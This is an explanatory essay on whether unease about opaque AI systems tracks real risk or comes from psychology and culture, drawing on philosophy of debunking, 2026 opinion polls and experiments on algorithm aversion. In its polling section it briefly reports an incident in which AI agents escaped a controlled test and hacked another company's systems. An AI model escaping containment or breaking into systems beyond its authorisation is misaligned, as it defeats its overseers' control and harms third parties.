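# Is unease about opaque AI rational, or a product of psychology and culture?

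## What is an opaque AI system, and what would make unease about one rational?

An AI system is opaque when its users or its makers cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Chatbots, image generators and most other systems built on neural networks are opaque, and this makes many people uneasy. They judge such systems dangerous, feel wary of them, or avoid them. One explanation is that opaque systems really do carry more risk, people pick up on that risk, and their unease would shrink if the risk did. A competing explanation is that the unease is a product of psychology or culture. On this view, people apply to machines the habits of mind they formed by dealing with other people, and they draw on films and novels in which machines turn on their makers, so they would be uneasy whatever the risk.

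The two are harder to pull apart than they look, partly because "opaque" and "rational" each have several meanings.

### How a trained network comes to be opaque

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, say a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple fixed function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer's results are the output, such as a score for "cat" or a probability for each word that could come next.

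Programmers write this scheme of multiplying and adding, but they don't write the weights, which usually start out random. In training, a program runs examples through the network and measures how far the output is from the wanted one. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times with more examples. A large language model ends up with billions of weights whose values no person chose.

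In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) contrast learned systems with hand-coded ones, whose decision rules people write themselves. One of their examples is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. A clerk can read that rule and notice that it may exclude women on maternity leave. If a trained network treated those women the same way, the effect would be spread over a great many weights that also contribute to other decisions, with no single line for the clerk to read. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can also become too complex for anyone to grasp, though someone can at least trace a single decision back through the rules that produced it.

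The makers of an AI system can print every one of its weights. Reading a billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years, and the reader would learn little. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes a similar point about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the turbulence in it.

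Opaque AI systems are usually called "black boxes", meaning systems whose inputs and outputs are all one can observe. The term fits the public, such as someone typing into a chatbot, better than it fits the makers. Engineers can see everything that happens between input and output, but they usually cannot explain why the system gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability research exists because of that gap, and tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

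### Opaque to whom, and for how long

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources. A firm may keep its system secret. The people the system affects may lack the technical skill to understand it, even if the firm published everything. Or people may be unable to follow the method itself, because it fits an enormous number of quantities at once and doesn't use the kind of steps people reason in. Only the third source applies to the system's makers, since they know the secrets and have the skill, and neither a disclosure law nor a programming course would remove it.

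Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to believe the result). It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

The weaker condition is very easy to meet. A gearbox, for example, is opaque to most drivers. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person, because one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. Opacity in this sense can hardly be a reason for alarm by itself, or everyone would have reason to be alarmed by nearly everything.

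Neural networks may meet the stronger condition, but this is less clear than some of the literature suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle and finds both in core aspects of virtually every system trained on large datasets. The case for opacity in practice is solid, because there are too many weights and connections to examine, and developers may retrain a model before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. The case for opacity in principle is weaker. One of its grounds is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws that govern a system, which implies that research could supply them. Humphreys himself allowed that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to its equations.

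In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) uses "standard opacity" for the ordinary case in which experts do not know how a program arrives at its output, and "deep opacity" for opacity that no expert could ever remove. Standard opacity is enough for the question of unease, because makers have to decide whether to release a system even when they cannot yet follow how it works.

Müller also describes a "shallow" opacity that has more to do with power than with mathematics. For example, a bank rejects a credit application and tells the customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. A customer who asks for the reason wants a justification, and an explanation of how the model's weights produced the decision would not provide one. The customer would still have this complaint if the system were perfectly safe. Pollsters who ask about discomfort with unexplained decisions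 may therefore mistake a grievance for fear.

Wood and Rebera argue that opacity makes a system's behaviour harder to predict and particular outputs harder to rule out, and that the damage this can do depends on what the system has the power to do. They imagine an opaque program that flags threats for a security service. It flags an unarmed person, an officer checks the footage and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same program, equally opaque, is put into a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, out of the operator's range, the same mistake can kill someone.

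Careful people also use opaque tools. According to Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which approximate an answer with random draws, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. If opacity does call for unease, the reason must be something that often accompanies it, such as high stakes or the lack of any other way to check the answer.

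### Three senses of "rational"

We judge the parts of unease by different standards. The judgement that a system is dangerous can be true or false, while the feeling of wariness can be in or out of proportion to the danger. Whether avoiding the system is reasonable depends on the alternatives. A patient who refuses an opaque diagnostic program is no safer if she then gets a worse diagnosis from a tired doctor. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm does at least as well. The parts of unease also don't always occur together. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and ask a chatbot for a recipe the same evening.

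Calling unease about an opaque AI system rational may mean that the system is in fact dangerous. It may also mean that the person's evidence supports believing it is dangerous, whether or not it is, or that being wary of such things works well on average, even if in this case there is no danger and no evidence of any.

Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, sets out the philosopher Ernest Sosa's terms, which help distinguish being right from having good grounds. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person formed it competently, and apt if it is true *because* the person formed it competently. Suppose a man distrusts a hospital's triage program because of a film he saw, and the program does misjudge one patient in ten. His belief is accurate but neither adroit nor apt. His doctor believes the program is safe because she read a careful trial that happened to miss the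 fault. Her belief is adroit but false. Anyone who defends public unease by pointing to a real hazard may have shown only that the unease is accurate, like the man's belief, and not that it was competently formed.

The idea of a habit that does well on average needs some arithmetic. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes a standard account of why people sense the presence of someone who is not there. Failing to notice a real enemy could be fatal, while a false alarm costs little, so the human tendency to detect agents is slightly over-sensitive. Let *p* be the chance that a thing of some kind is dangerous, *L* the loss from ignoring a real danger, and *c* the cost of a needless alarm. Assume that wariness averts the loss and costs nothing extra when the danger is real. A person who is always wary then pays (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and a person who is never wary pays *pL*. Wariness is cheaper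 whenever

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a missed danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. At *p* = 2%, the wary person is wrong 98 times in 100, but their expected loss is still less than half that of the unwary person (0.98*c* against 2*c*).

A habit like this can be an excellent policy even if nearly every judgement it produces is false. It would then fail the usual philosophical test of a reliable process, which, as Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, requires many more true beliefs than false ones. The policy's value also depends on how likely and how harmful its errors are. A false alarm about rustling leaves causes a moment's fright, while one about a medical program can lead someone to reject a correct diagnosis, and a habit formed in response to rustling leaves doesn't adjust for that difference.

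### Why the origin of a belief does not refute it

People who describe unease about AI as an artefact of psychology or culture usually mean to discredit it. Philosophers call this debunking, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the structure of such arguments. One premise states what causes a belief, and the other states that this cause is "off track", meaning it does not lead people towards the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is a belief settled by a coin toss. For AI, the argument might be that people judge opaque systems dangerous because they learned to from films, and would have learned the same thing from films if the systems were harmless. Their judgement would therefore be unjustified. A debunking explanation of a belief is one that would apply equally if the belief were false.

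Inferring from these premises that the systems are safe would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as a refutation of it. Kahane illustrates this with the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find a flaw in Marx's reasons. Klement adds that a haphazard source is not even evidence of falsehood, since a magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin requires a source that is wrong much more often than right, and it would be strange to claim that of science fiction.

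A belief's origins do matter when there is little else to go on. In *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), Boudry argues that the psychological roots of religious belief are relevant only because there is no incontrovertible evidence for God. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, recommends giving technical arguments, where they exist, priority over psychoanalysing the people who hold a view. For opaque AI, this means asking whether opacity is dangerous before asking why people think it is.

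Debunking can also undermine both sides of a dispute, as Kahane warns. A person may be at ease with an opaque system because its interface is friendly or because his salary depends on it, and either would put him just as much at ease if the system were dangerous.

Many causal explanations of a belief do not debunk it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a belief that Tom's new baby is a boy, which rests on a memory that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. Someone who worries about opaque AI because she read an incident report is in the same position. Amia Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* observes that people hold all their beliefs because of contingent facts about themselves, such as where and when they were born. Finding a psychological or cultural cause of unease therefore does not settle whether the unease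 is rational, unless someone also shows that the cause would produce it regardless of the actual risk.

A common way to test this is to ask whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. Thurow reports a well-known difficulty with this test. A drunk and unskilled player throws a dart backwards over his shoulder, confident that he will miss the bullseye. His confidence is justified, but he would have been just as confident on the one occasion when he hit. Similarly, a person who has seen many opaque systems fail may reasonably distrust the next one, and would distrust it even if it were sound. One person's belief about one system therefore cannot settle the question, but a comparison across levels of risk can do better. Unease *tracks* risk if it would be stronger at higher risk and weaker at lower risk.

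Tracking in this sense comes in degrees, and the two explanations can then both be partly true. As a rough sketch, write the strength of someone's unease as

*U* = *a* + *bR* + *dF*,

where *R* is the risk, *F* stands for features of presentation that carry no information about risk (a humanlike face, an ominous name), and *a* is the unease the person would bring to any machine at all. With *b* at zero the unease is pure artefact. With *a* and *d* at zero and *b* positive it is pure tracking. Nothing prevents all three from being positive, and they may differ between people, or between one person's judgements and the same person's feelings.

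*Genetic explanations of religious belief* (1975) makes the matching point about faith, that reasons might still have played some part in a conviction even if factors unrelated to reasons were both necessary and sufficient for it. This is an obstacle for the debunker, because on Kahane's account the off-track cause must leave no room for processes that track the truth. A film may have started someone worrying, but she may now worry because of technical evidence she read later. Or the film may have determined which evidence she found convincing. Kahane distinguishes the first case, as justification, from the second, as rationalisation after the fact, but a survey answer would look the same in both.

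### Four tests

Evidence of four kinds could shift the balance between the explanations.

| Question | If unease tracks risk | If unease is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Does opacity itself predict danger? | Yes: opaque systems fail or hide faults more often than comparable legible ones | No prediction either way |
| Does unease change when only the risk changes? | It rises and falls with the risk | It stays about the same |
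| Does unease change when only the presentation changes? | It stays about the same | It shifts with faces, names and stories |
| Does unease survive greater knowledge and comparison between cultures? | Informed people keep it or move it towards the actual risk; cultures that face the same systems roughly agree | It fades with knowledge; it varies between cultures if local stories cause it, and does not if a shared habit of mind does |

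Whether opacity predicts danger depends on the systems, not on how people react to them. The usual argument that it does is probabilistic, because only some of the ways a system might work unseen are safe. Even if opacity does predict danger, that would not show that this is why the public is uneasy. A fair test also has to compare opaque and legible systems with similar tasks and power, since the unemployment benefit rule was fully legible and could still do harm.

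To isolate the effect of risk on unease, an experiment would keep a system's name and setting the same, vary only its error rate or the harm an error causes, and tell participants about the difference so that they could respond to it. Moving Wood and Rebera's security program from an officer's screen to an autonomous weapon would be a less clean test, because it changes the presentation along with the risk. People whose unease tracks risk should fear the program more inside the weapon, but the word "weapon" is itself frightening.

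Changing only the presentation means giving the same system a face, or an explanation with no content, and seeing whether unease changes. An empty explanation might reassure people through the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it. A change in unease would count against tracking, though not always, because presentation is sometimes evidence. For example, a firm that explains its product may be more careful than one that doesn't.

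Comparing unease across levels of knowledge and across cultures is the messiest test. Experts choose their field, so their views may partly reflect who entered it. Kahane cites a remark that philosophers' agreement on a famous thought experiment proves little if the students who were unconvinced by it seldom became philosophers. Similarly, people whom AI frightens may stay out of the field, or may join it to work on safety. Countries differ in the systems they use and how they regulate them, as well as in the stories they tell, so a gap in unease between two countries could reflect a gap in risk. Similar unease in both countries would count against local stories as the cause, but an over-sensitive tendency to detect agents would produce the same result if all humans share it.

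## How worried are people about AI, and how much of the worry concerns opacity?

Roughly half of American adults say AI concerns them more than it excites them. It is harder to say how much of that concern is about opacity, because pollsters ask about jobs, hacking, extinction and the conduct of companies, but rarely about whether it bothers people that nobody can follow how these systems work. Opacity's share has to be inferred by comparing answers to the other questions, and from experiments on what makes people accept AI.

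### How many people are worried

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of the 3,488 people it surveyed on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The margin of error was 1.8 points.

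*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the 52% with 37% in 2021. But Pew worded the question differently in 2021 and opened it with a description of programs that learn human tasks, so December 2022, when the figure was 38%, is a safer starting point. The figure reached 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Almost all of the rise therefore came in the first eight months or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

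AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and if unease tracked risk, one might expect it to have grown too. But Pew's question would not capture much of that growth because it measures only which of two feelings is stronger. Someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

Although the total stayed flat, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise among adults under 30, 47% of whom now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. Young people may have become more concerned because they have more to lose if AI takes entry-level jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Expected job losses don't explain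 the fall in concern among the older group, though. Over the same two years, the share of that group expecting job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while its concern fell by nine points.

Answers about human extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) covers a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll published a fourth in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

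| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
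| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned and the 17% who told Politico's pollsters they were almost certain may well reflect the same public attitude, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. The Politico poll began interviews the day after the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a slowdown, and the headlines may have increased the worry it recorded. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 26% of the same respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

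People can also say that AI may end humanity without being preoccupied with it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they don't feel what they report, or perhaps they feel it but doubt that an election could do anything about it.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change the answers?

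In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Straits Times article on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, mentions the incident. Pew published its 52% figure in August but conducted its interviews before the hack, so the figure cannot show any effect of the hack on opinion.

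Quinnipiac's polls provide the best comparison. For its March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. The two-point difference is within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. The larger shift came earlier, since only 44% had expected more harm in April 2025.

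In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March, but the three-point rise from August's 36% could be chance, as could any gap of up to about four points with samples of this size. The August poll also came after the hack, so the change between those two months is weak evidence of the hack's effect.

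Polls on the pace of AI don't fill the gap, because their results don't form a trend. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that figure from an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75% and turn the published rise and fall into a steady decline, but that decline would be no more trustworthy.

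YouGov itself reads the data the other way, titling its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Another YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years separate the two readings, so the change can't be attributed to the hack. Liberals and conservatives live with the same AI systems, so a change in the risk should have affected both groups. Either they hear different evidence, or political loyalty explains part of the difference.

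Quinnipiac's flat result is only weak evidence against tracking. Its question is about daily life, and a hack by test agents has little bearing on whether AI will help someone write a letter. People who already expected such failures also had no reason to change their answer after one occurred. To test tracking properly, a pollster would have had to ask before and after the hack whether AI companies can control their systems.

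### What people say they fear

Job loss is at or near the top of most lists of worries about AI. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% that economic inequality would increase. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps.

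Most of these harms don't require opacity. For example, a program that did an accountant's work would put the accountant out of a job even if everyone could read its code.

The same goes for deliberate misuse, which people fear more than they fear AI acting by itself. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which most Americans worried that AI will act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use it to harm others. Opacity matters more to the fear of losing control than to the fear of misuse. Someone who misuses a system relies on it to do what he asks, but nobody can be sure what an agent will do if nobody can follow how it decides. The fear of losing control is common too. In the AP-NORC poll,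 about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The Associated Press interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota about that poll. His main concern was his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said people relate to it. No poll percentage could show how much of his unease came from his forecast about trucking and how much from the film.

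Distrust of companies is at least as widespread as any of these fears. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In its March poll, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. That complaint concerns opacity only in the sense of secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources. Businesses could answer it by disclosing how they use AI, even if their own engineers could not explain any of its outputs.

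SCIMEP's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from a research group at the University of Wisconsin, comes closer to measuring worry about opacity. It found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will "have unintended outcomes that are harmful". People who expect unintended outcomes presumably think AI's makers can't fully predict how it will behave. However, 51.7% agreed that the unintended outcomes would be valuable, so at least 21% must have agreed with both statements and don't see unpredictability simply as a reason for alarm.

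Even when people choose their own topics, concern about opacity is mixed with other complaints. YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations about AI, and 32% of respondents discussed corporate responsibility. That theme covers profit motives, transparency, and the need for companies to explain what their systems can and cannot do.

Quinnipiac's two earlier polls can be used to check roughly which complaint drives the general worry. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14, from 56% to 70%. The share who wanted more transparency from businesses hardly changed. If secrecy had caused the rise in worry, complaints about it would probably have risen too. However, this comparison covers only opacity that firms choose, and people may have been just as bothered throughout by opacity that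 firms don't choose.

The worry also varies by setting. In March, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, and 64% expected the same in education. Language models are no easier to understand in a clinic than in a classroom, so opacity alone can't explain the gap. People may think AI has more to offer in health care.

### Why stated reasons may understate opacity

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, studied unprompted complaints. They collected discussions of seven chatbots on 51 Reddit forums from November 2022 to June 2025 and filtered them to 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model sorted the risks that users described into the seven categories of a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The most frequent category was "valid and reliable", which covers wrong answers and other failures to do the job. Explainability was among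 the less frequent categories, and users tended to treat a lack of it as an acceptable trade-off.

The small number of complaints about opacity doesn't establish that it barely troubles the people who use these systems. Li, Ma and colleagues also connect a separate category, "Accountable and transparent", with the opacity of the model, so complaints about opacity may be split between two categories. The language model that sorted the entries chose the right category for 87% of 200 hand-labelled ones, and if 13% of labels are wrong, the size of a rare category is very uncertain. Anyone who avoided chatbots because of their opacity would also have had few experiences to post.

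A more basic reason to doubt the reasons people give is that they name the harm they fear, whereas opacity is usually a condition that makes the harm harder to prevent. Suppose a chatbot gives a student a false date and she complains that it makes things up. Her complaint would be classed as one about reliability, but opacity is part of the problem. If she could see how the chatbot arrived at its answers, she could tell which to trust, and the error would do little harm. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI may escape human control may be worried partly because nobody can inspect what it is doing, but a pollster who offers only a fixed list of harms won't find that out.

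Research on other hazards suggests how worry and opacity might be connected. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of technologies and activities on a range of qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he could summarise them with two dimensions. The first, which he called dread, is high when people feel they can't control a hazard and it seems catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. The second, unfamiliarity or unknown risk, is high when a hazard's effects are new, delayed or hard to observe, and when the people exposed to it or scientists don't understand it. Nuclear power scored high on both, while microwave ovens scored high on unfamiliarity but low on dread.

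Dread predicted how risky the public thought a hazard was, and how strictly it wanted the government to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity did. Opacity is mainly a kind of unfamiliarity. If AI resembles Slovic's other hazards, opacity by itself should alarm people about as much as microwave ovens do, and the alarm should come from extinction, loss of control and unfairly distributed harm. Polls loosely fit this pattern, though their questions differ from Slovic's rating scales. Opacity could still add to dread indirectly, because people may feel unable to control a powerful system they don't understand.

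### Does opacity make people less willing to use AI?

Unease also includes avoidance, which researchers can study without relying on the reasons people give. *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (Haslam, 2023) summarises a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on why people resist AI tools, led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard and co-authored by Haslam. The reasons are that people see AI as opaque, unfeeling, rigid, too autonomous, and non-human. Haslam puts opacity first. Because the workings of AI seem mysterious, Haslam says, people tend to distrust and fear it, and may then rely on human judgement even when the AI is better.

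He treats all five as obstacles to adopting a beneficial technology, but only some rest on mistakes. Most current AI tools can learn, so the belief that they are rigid is out of date, and AI can do many of the tasks that people think require feeling. But the belief that AI is opaque is correct. A critic of resistance based on that belief would have to show that distrust is the wrong response to a real lack of understanding, which is harder than correcting a misconception.

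Haslam reports that clear explanations of how a tool works can reduce resistance to it, but that overly simple ones make people less likely to follow its recommendations, because they want the tool to seem complex enough for its task. Opacity alone doesn't seem to explain the resistance, because if it did, the simplest explanation should work best. People seem to use complexity as a clue to whether the tool is any good.

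Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, examine how transparency, capability and other characteristics affect acceptance of AI, meaning how favourably people respond to AI as a substitute for a human in some task. Their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, combines 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with over 119,000 participants. It covers eight characteristics that designers can change: capability, transparency, reliability, humanlike features, breadth of expertise, human involvement, the AI's role, and cost. In their summary, they list capability, role, breadth of expertise and humanlike features as significant influences on acceptance, but not transparency. This is a hint that transparency matters less than capability, but they don't present the list as complete, so transparency may still have an effect.

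They also found that the overall reluctance to accept AI is small and has been decreasing, while polls show Americans becoming more pessimistic about it. Quinnipiac found both trends in the same survey. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%.

A question in Quinnipiac's March poll roughly measures how many people would still avoid AI if it were proven more accurate than a human. Asked to suppose this about an AI tool that reads medical scans, 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14% only on a human, and 81% on both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the 81% as a sign of distrust, but a doctor and a program may catch different mistakes, so using both could be more accurate than using the program alone. The 14% are the clearer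 case of algorithm aversion, because they would give up accuracy to avoid the AI.

Greater capability eases some worries about AI and increases others. Patients have more reason to accept a program that reads scans better. But a program that gets better at breaking into computers is both more useful to a security firm and more dangerous if it escapes the firm's control. Experiments on acceptance mostly measure the first effect, so even if they found that transparency matters little, they wouldn't show how much opacity adds to the fear of powerful systems.

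## Are human decision-makers any less opaque than machines?

A patient who turns down an opaque diagnostic program usually sees a doctor instead, and nobody can follow what happens in the doctor's brain either. If people tolerate opacity in doctors, judges and recruiters and object to it only in machines, opacity can't be the whole reason for their unease. They may overestimate how well they can see into other people's minds.

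### Why other people seem easier to understand

One reason may be the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. In the standard experiment, participants rate how well they understand something such as a zip, write out how it works in as much detail as they can, and then rate their understanding again, usually lower. Psychologists have found the same illusion for natural phenomena and public policies. Keil's explanation is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it.

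In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether the illusion is stronger for human decision-makers than for algorithms. They ran three experiments, on parole, hiring and medical scans, each with about 400 online participants. Half read about a human making the decision and half about an algorithm making it. Some rated their understanding straight away, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Others gave a rating after explaining in detail how the human or the algorithm decides, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know.

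| Decision | Human, before explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole (judge) | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Hiring (recruiter) | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans (radiologist) | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In the parole experiment, people who hadn't yet tried to explain anything rated the judge 1.39 points above the algorithm. Among those who had tried, the gap was 0.19. The algorithm's ratings started lower and had less room to fall, but this doesn't fully explain why the judge's ratings fell further. They fell almost halfway to the bottom of the scale, while the algorithm's fell less than a third of the way.

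Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion comes partly from projection. When people wonder how a judge assesses a prisoner, they imagine how they would do it themselves and mistake this for knowledge of the judge. They do this less with an algorithm because it is less like them. To test the idea, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, against 3.76 in the second, while ratings for an algorithm were practically the same (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. Their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist's decisions then fell by only 0.36 points when they tried to explain them, compared with 1.06 for people who had not done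 the writing exercise. In these two experiments the same people gave ratings before and after explaining, whereas the ratings in the table come from different people.

These figures are all self-ratings by online volunteers, who had no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked. In the hiring experiment, a gap of 0.80 remained even after participants had tried to explain how the decisions were made. They may actually know more about recruiters than about hiring algorithms, since most adults have had a job interview.

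These experiments strongly support a narrow version of the view that unease is partly an artefact. People overrated their understanding of algorithms too, so they are right that algorithms are hard to understand, but they overrated their understanding of other people more. Someone who notices that mistake could as easily become warier of judges as calmer about algorithms. Projection can also be a decent way to predict what a person will do. Someone who imagines herself as the judge may correctly guess that he will be harder on a violent offender, even if she has no idea how his brain works.

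*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) studied how the illusion affects people's willingness to use medical algorithms. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and were more reluctant to use the algorithm as a result. A brief explanation of how an algorithm identifies skin cancer made people more willing to use it, almost closing the gap in willingness between doctor and algorithm in one experiment and roughly halving it in another.

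The researchers also ran Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. In one version they wrote only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. In the other they added that it compares the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the second version about twice as often (6.4% against 3.3%). The added explanation didn't mention how often the algorithm is wrong, so interest in the app rose without any change in the risk. However, a click may reflect curiosity more than trust.

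*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* reports a similar pattern in a hospital service that prepares intravenous drugs. Patients felt they understood the AI less than the human staff, and they also trusted it less. The paper suggests that the lack of understanding may be the reason.

### The double standard argument

In 2013 an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. As Bonezzi and colleagues recount, he appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary, so he couldn't find out how it had rated him. If the judge had assessed him unaided, Loomis could not have found out much about how the judge reached that assessment either.

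Objections like his often rest on a double standard, according to Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. The philosopher Scott Hill, one of their critics, reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are at least as transparent, people are mistaken to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
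3. So people are mistaken to have that concern.

The evidence for premise 1 is that people often don't know why they decide as they do. Bonezzi and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, no one mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

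Zerilli and colleagues argue that professionals are no exception. They cite a review that found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, even though judges have practice setting such material aside. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, so these assessments go largely unexamined. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence and the weight he gave each, but he can't explain how his brain arrived at those weights.

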